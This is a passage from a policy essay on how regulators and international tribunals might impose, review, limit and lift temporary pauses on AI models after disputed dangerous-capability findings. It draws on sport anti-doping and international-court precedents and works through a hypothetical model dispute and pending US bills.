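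The automatic measures should be the least disruptive ones. The developer would have to keep a copy of the model, delay any release of its weights and apply its strictest filters to the dangerous subject. On the invented figures used earlier, even a 1 per cent chance that the finding is right would justify delaying the weights and adding the filters. Pausing deployment entirely or halting training is far more disruptive, so the authority should have to decide on either step and explain why the automatic measures are not enough.

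Automatic rules can be harsher in sport because a suspension mostly affects one athlete, while a pause on a popular AI model also affects hospitals, schools and small firms that did nothing to cause the dispute. Some automatic response is still useful for AI because the government may be a customer of the developer or regard it as a national champion. Officials will find it easier to resist lobbying over a measure they cannot waive.

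An authority must also be able to act within hours if people are already using a model to prepare an attack. In that case, it could order a full pause first and send its written reasons within 48 hours.

### A second test on a preserved copy

Evaluators can test a saved copy of a model as often as they like, whereas a laboratory can use up a runner's B sample. The developer should save the exact version that the first evaluator tested, together with its instructions, software tools and filters, and give the authority a digital fingerprint of the files. If the developer retrained the model before the second test and the result changed, nobody could tell whether the first result was wrong or the developer had fixed the problem.

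The authority should choose a different organisation for the second test. That organisation should repeat the original test to catch mistakes in how the first evaluator ran it, then try a method of its own in case the original test measured the wrong thing. More organisations should soon be able to do this work. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor should not run the second test on a client's model, but it could run one on another company's model.

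Sport's rule for conflicting results needs to change for AI models. In sport, a suspension based on an A sample ends if the B sample fails to confirm the finding. But two evaluators of an AI model may disagree only because one tried harder. If the first gets the model to design a working cyberattack after 200 attempts and the second gives up after 20, the second result does not cancel the first. The authority should give the first evaluator one chance to reproduce its result in front of the second, and end the measure if the first evaluator fails.

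### An application to a single decision-maker

A developer should be able to apply to lift the measure on the day it starts, and someone outside the authority should decide. Sport sends these appeals to a single CAS arbitrator, and a tennis tribunal chair, acting alone, lifted Jannik Sinner's first suspension in a day. One person can decide faster than a panel, whose members must find a date when they are all free. Whoever decides an AI case would also need a security clearance and technical advisers, and both sides should see the advice so they can correct it. The law should also set a deadline of seven days, which the Code does not.

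The decision-maker could lift or narrow the measure on any of these grounds:

- The finding is probably wrong.
- New safeguards have removed most of the danger.
- People can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, so the measure prevents little harm.
- A less restrictive measure would work nearly as well.

The first ground resembles the Code's main test, but the Code's standard of proof is too low for the most serious dangers. To get a suspension lifted, an athlete needs only a "well-founded assertion", which is less than she must prove at the final hearing. A developer facing a finding about biological weapons should have to show that the finding is clearly wrong. The second ground would have suited Anthropic in the Fable 5 dispute, because the company could have applied as soon as its new classifier was ready. The third has no equivalent in sport, where an athlete cannot defend herself by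 showing that her rivals also dope.

Customers should also be able to apply for exemptions. Legion LegalTech had to sue the federal government to argue that it needed Fable 5. A hospital that can show it uses a paused model safely should be able to send the decision-maker a short application instead of suing.

### An end date

A provisional suspension in sport usually has no end date, although CAS set one for the skier Alexander Legkov. The Atlantic Council proposes that an emergency order on an AI model should expire after 30 days unless the government renews it with new evidence. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days, so this limit would not have shortened them. It would matter more in a dispute over what a model can do, because such a dispute could last for months.

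Requiring new evidence would be too strict for some of those disputes. If the second evaluator is running a three-month trial with volunteers, it may have nothing to report after 30 days. The authority should be able to renew the order if the test is on schedule and the risk has not fallen. The law could prevent endless renewals by capping the total at 120 days, after which only a final ruling could keep the model off the market.

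Deadlines can also let a dangerous model through if the evaluator is too short of staff to meet them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes this weakness in a framework that requires CAISI to test models before release but lets developers go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. The requirement therefore works only if CAISI has the capacity to finish testing on time, and the Atlantic Council describes CAISI as underfunded. To reduce this risk, the clock should stop whenever the developer withholds access to the model, and the less burdensome automatic measures should stay in place until the final ruling, even if a full pause expires.

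### Credit and compensation

An athlete's time under provisional suspension counts towards any later ban. A company rarely faces a fixed ban, but crediting time already served could still be useful if Congress adopts Amodei's proposed waiting period before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Under a 60-day rule, if the authority has stopped that use for 40 days during a dispute, the developer should have to wait only 20 more. A developer that stops voluntarily should get the same credit, as an athlete does after accepting a suspension in writing. Otherwise it would gain nothing by stopping before the authority ordered it to.

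Credit doesn't help a developer whose model turns out to be harmless. The government could refund its legal fees and the cost of the second test, as suggested earlier for athletes. Compensating it for all its lost sales would cost much more, perhaps $1 billion in the earlier example, and the authority might fail to act when it should for fear of that bill. A levy on the largest developers could fund capped compensation, with some of the money reserved for small customers. A developer that hid test results should get no refund or compensation.

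### What to publish

The authority should announce the measure on the day it starts, naming the model, the type of danger, the restriction and the end date. Tennis authorities delay announcing provisional suspensions to protect players' reputations, but a company has a weaker claim to privacy. Public notice matters most for a training halt, which outsiders might never detect. If the developer is publicly traded, as Anthropic now is, a secret halt would also give insiders information that other investors lacked.

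The authority should keep secret any part of the evidence that explains how to get past a model's filters, because it could help an attacker. If the method still works, the authority could delay the whole announcement for a few days while the developer repairs the filters. But the developer's cleared staff must see all the evidence so that they can respond to it.

The Atlantic Council would also send the finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both houses of Congress within 48 hours. The decision-maker should check what the authority has withheld from the public, since the authority could cite danger to hide a weak case as well as to protect information such as a recipe for a weapon. Once the dispute is over, the authority should publish as full an account as it safely can.

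### One finding, day by day

Suppose an American developer has released a model called Heron and plans to publish its weights in April 2027. An evaluator then runs a trial and finds that Heron more than doubles the number of steps novices can complete towards making a dangerous virus. The developer says the trial was flawed.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The authority and the developer receive the written finding. The developer saves a copy of Heron, tightens its biology filters and postpones the release of the weights. |
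| Wednesday 3 March | The authority thinks the finding has a 60 per cent chance of being right. It pauses public use of Heron until 2 April and announces the pause. |
| Friday 5 March | The congressional committees receive the full finding, and a second evaluator receives the saved copy. |
| Monday 8 March | The developer applies to lift the pause, arguing that some of the "novices" already had laboratory training. |
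| Monday 15 March | The decision-maker refuses, because the developer has not shown how many had training. She exempts two hospitals. |
| Thursday 1 April | The second evaluator reports that a third of the people who used Heron had laboratory training. Its own trial is half finished. |
| Friday 2 April | The authority lets the pause expire but keeps the filters and the delay on the weights. |
| Friday 23 April | The second trial finds that Heron helps only slightly. |
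| Monday 31 May | The final ruling rejects the finding. The developer relaxes the filters, publishes the weights and claims a refund of its costs. |

The public loses access to Heron for 30 days, about a third of the time the dispute takes. The authority lets the pause expire on 2 April because the finding now looks only 25 per cent likely to be right. That likelihood still justifies the filters, but on the earlier figures, adding a full pause is justified only if the likelihood is above 32 per cent.

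If the second trial had confirmed the finding on 23 April, the authority could have ordered a new pause. People would have been using a dangerous model for three weeks with only filters to prevent misuse, which is the drawback of letting the first order expire. The weights would have remained unpublished, so the developer could still have withdrawn the model.

### From a voluntary scheme to bills in Congress

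In 2023, three years before the Fable 5 dispute, Alaga and Schuett proposed this kind of pause in *Coordinated pausing*. A developer would stop training and deploying any model that failed a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers would then pause similar models and stop publishing related research until they had adequate safety measures. The scheme could be voluntary, contractual or required by law. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities.

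Pausing similar models, rather than only one, prevents an attacker from switching to a competitor's product. But it also multiplies the harm from a mistaken finding, and none of the scheme's five steps deals with a developer that rejects the result. It would be safer to have a second evaluator confirm the finding before testing the rival models. According to the paper, an agreement between competitors to pause could also break antitrust law, which is a good reason to have a public authority give the order. The paper's advice to developers is still useful: they should decide in advance what else to do with their chips during a pause, and avoid promising release dates.

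Anthropic's June 2026 framework would give the government legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, with fines that are based on a company's worldwide revenue and rise for repeat offences. It also calls for safeguards against misuse of that power. The framework counts automated AI research among its four main risks, but a developer can automate its research without deploying a model to the public.

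In November Amodei argued that the government should also be able to block training and internal use. He wanted a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had been subject to such a call in June and would benefit from clearer rules, but that does not make the request unreasonable.

Researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, support the blocking power but expect it to work badly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the science of risk assessment is too immature for officials to avoid contested judgement calls. The group would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would avoid many of these disputes because it would apply to everybody without a finding against any particular model. But it would not address a model already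 on sale that can help somebody make a weapon, so a government could reasonably want both a cap and the blocking power.

The group's forecasts also suggest which temporary measures would slow automated research most:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, while other research continues | 2–3 days before dangerous abilities arrive |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks before AI research is fully automated |
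| 60–90-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 months before AI research is fully automated |

These are median estimates from one group's forecasting model, and Lifland gives wide ranges around the longer waiting period. They still suggest that an authority worried about automated research should restrict the use of new models in that research before it halts any training run.

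In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The bill would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A company could have challenged a block in federal court. The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

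The talks had stalled by 29 September, when Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the senators might not manage to introduce a bill before the November election. On 4 December Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on advanced AI, and the senators' draft was not among them. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how:

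- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and set binding safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent evaluators and has no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. It would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of its other rules would take effect after 18 months. Its sponsors promise due process, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power as one for "serious and immediate danger". The rules on evidence, review and expiry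 should start on the same day as that power. Otherwise, for a year and a half, the secretary could issue orders much like the one that shut down Fable 5.

A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with how a developer would carry out an order. According to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the homeland security secretary could order a slowdown or a shutdown. Being able to slow a system is useful in a dispute because it gives the authority an option between doing nothing and cutting off every user.

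### When the dispute is between countries

Suppose the United States and China have signed a treaty limiting AI development, and one accuses the other of a forbidden training run. Neither country's regulators can order the other to stop, but international courts already issue temporary orders, called provisional measures, in disputes between states.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears cases between states in The Hague. Article 41 of its Statute lets it order whatever temporary measures are needed to protect either side's rights until it decides the case. The state that asks must show four things:

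- The Court probably has jurisdiction.
- The rights it claims are plausible.
- The measures it wants would protect those rights.
- There is an urgent risk of irreparable harm before the final judgment.

"Plausible" is a low standard, much like the "reasonable possibility" that was enough to suspend Legkov. It lets the Court act before it has examined all the evidence.

The Court can act within a day. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. The state had not told him that he had a right to help from his consulate. The Court issued an order the next day, and Arizona executed him that evening. In 2001 the Court ruled that its provisional measures are legally binding and that the United States had breached the 1999 order.

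Article 290 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea would suit AI better. It lets a court order provisional measures to protect the parties' rights or to prevent "serious harm to the marine environment". A country can therefore ask for an order to protect something that belongs to neither side. An AI treaty should let a tribunal act to protect the public, including people in countries not involved in the dispute.

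Article 290 also lets the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea issue an urgent order while the parties are still setting up an arbitration panel. The panel can later change or cancel the order.

Australia and New Zealand used this procedure in 1999 to stop Japan's experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna. The two sides' scientists disagreed about whether the extra catch endangered the stock. The tribunal said it could not settle the scientific question, but the countries should act with "prudence and caution". Four weeks after the request, it told all three to stop experimental fishing unless the others agreed or the catch counted towards the country's existing quota. Japan had been under the order for almost a year when the arbitration panel decided that it had no jurisdiction over the case and cancelled the order.

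That case is a close precedent for a disputed threshold finding. The judges acted before the scientists agreed, and their order limited one activity without closing the whole fishery. An AI treaty should state clearly which disputes its tribunal can hear, to reduce the risk of a mistaken order. It could not simply rely on the ICJ, because neither the United States nor China accepts that court's general jurisdiction. Both would have to accept the court's jurisdiction in the treaty itself.

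Article XI of the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues requires an accused country to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or restrict the country's AI activities, but Article XI does not provide for a temporary halt while the Council decides.

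The accuser can also ask for a challenge inspection. If the Council calls for one, the suspected country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Council must agree by consensus, so China or the United States could apparently block an inspection of its own data centres.

A country that does not want to wait can take "Protective Actions" under Article XII against a state or anybody else, if there is credible evidence of a forbidden project. These actions can include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. They should be a last resort, and the country must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. The Council reviews each action, but a review cannot undo an air strike on a data centre that turns out to have had no part in a forbidden project.

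The draft's short deadlines are meant to persuade countries to wait for a ruling before they attack. A temporary order would give them another reason to wait. If the United States complained on 1 March, China would have to explain itself by 6 March. By 10 March, a standing arbitrator could order China to halt the suspected training run for 30 days and admit inspectors. The arbitrator should not need the accused country's consent for either step. While China complied, the treaty would bar the United States from taking Protective Actions over that run.

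### Would companies and countries abuse the rules?

Developers might test less if a bad result could make them lose a product. The Atlantic Council similarly warns that companies may stop telling CAISI things if what they share can lead to enforcement. It recommends that the threshold for a review not depend on what companies volunteer. Sport avoids the problem by making tests compulsory and treating a refusal to give a sample as a violation. An AI law could do the same, with outside evaluators choosing the tests. A developer could still make its own tests too easy, so evaluators need enough access and computing time to test the model more rigorously than the developer did. The law could also reward honesty by letting a developer propose the first set of restrictions if it reports a dangerous result itself.

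Rivals have a reason to complain about a leading model, since even a short pause could win them customers. But a rival may also be the first to notice a real danger, and Amazon, which reported the Fable 5 bypass, had invested in Anthropic. The law should let anyone submit evidence but allow a measure only after an independent evaluator has reproduced the problem. The authority should then run the same test on similar models, including the complainant's, so that a company exaggerating a common weakness would put its own product at risk. The draft treaty limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country's territory, which would restrict harassment between countries but might also help a country with many secret sites.

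Powerful states sometimes ignore temporary orders. In June 1973 the ICJ told France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped radioactive fallout on Australia, and France carried out more atmospheric tests that summer and the next. In 2013 Russia refused to take part when the Netherlands asked the law of the sea tribunal to order the release of the Greenpeace ship Arctic Sunrise and its crew. Russia later released them under its own laws and, in 2019, agreed to pay the Netherlands €2.7 million. An order cannot force a determined government to stop training a model, but it gives other countries a clear test of that government's intentions, because a state with nothing to hide can comply for 30 days without losing much. A state that refuses both the halt and the inspection gives the others a much stronger case for sanctions.

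Governments can also use temporary orders as bargaining tools. The Atlantic Council hopes that a 30-day expiry would prevent this, but Anthropic made promises about future models after only 18 days. Besides an expiry date, the rules should let the authority demand only changes that reduce the danger described in its written finding. If the finding concerns a gap in a model's cyber filters, the authority could ask for better filters but not for early access to the company's next model. The decision-maker should approve any settlement, and the authority should publish its terms. A developer might still offer more in private to please officials, but it would have less reason to if it could get an independent ruling within a week.
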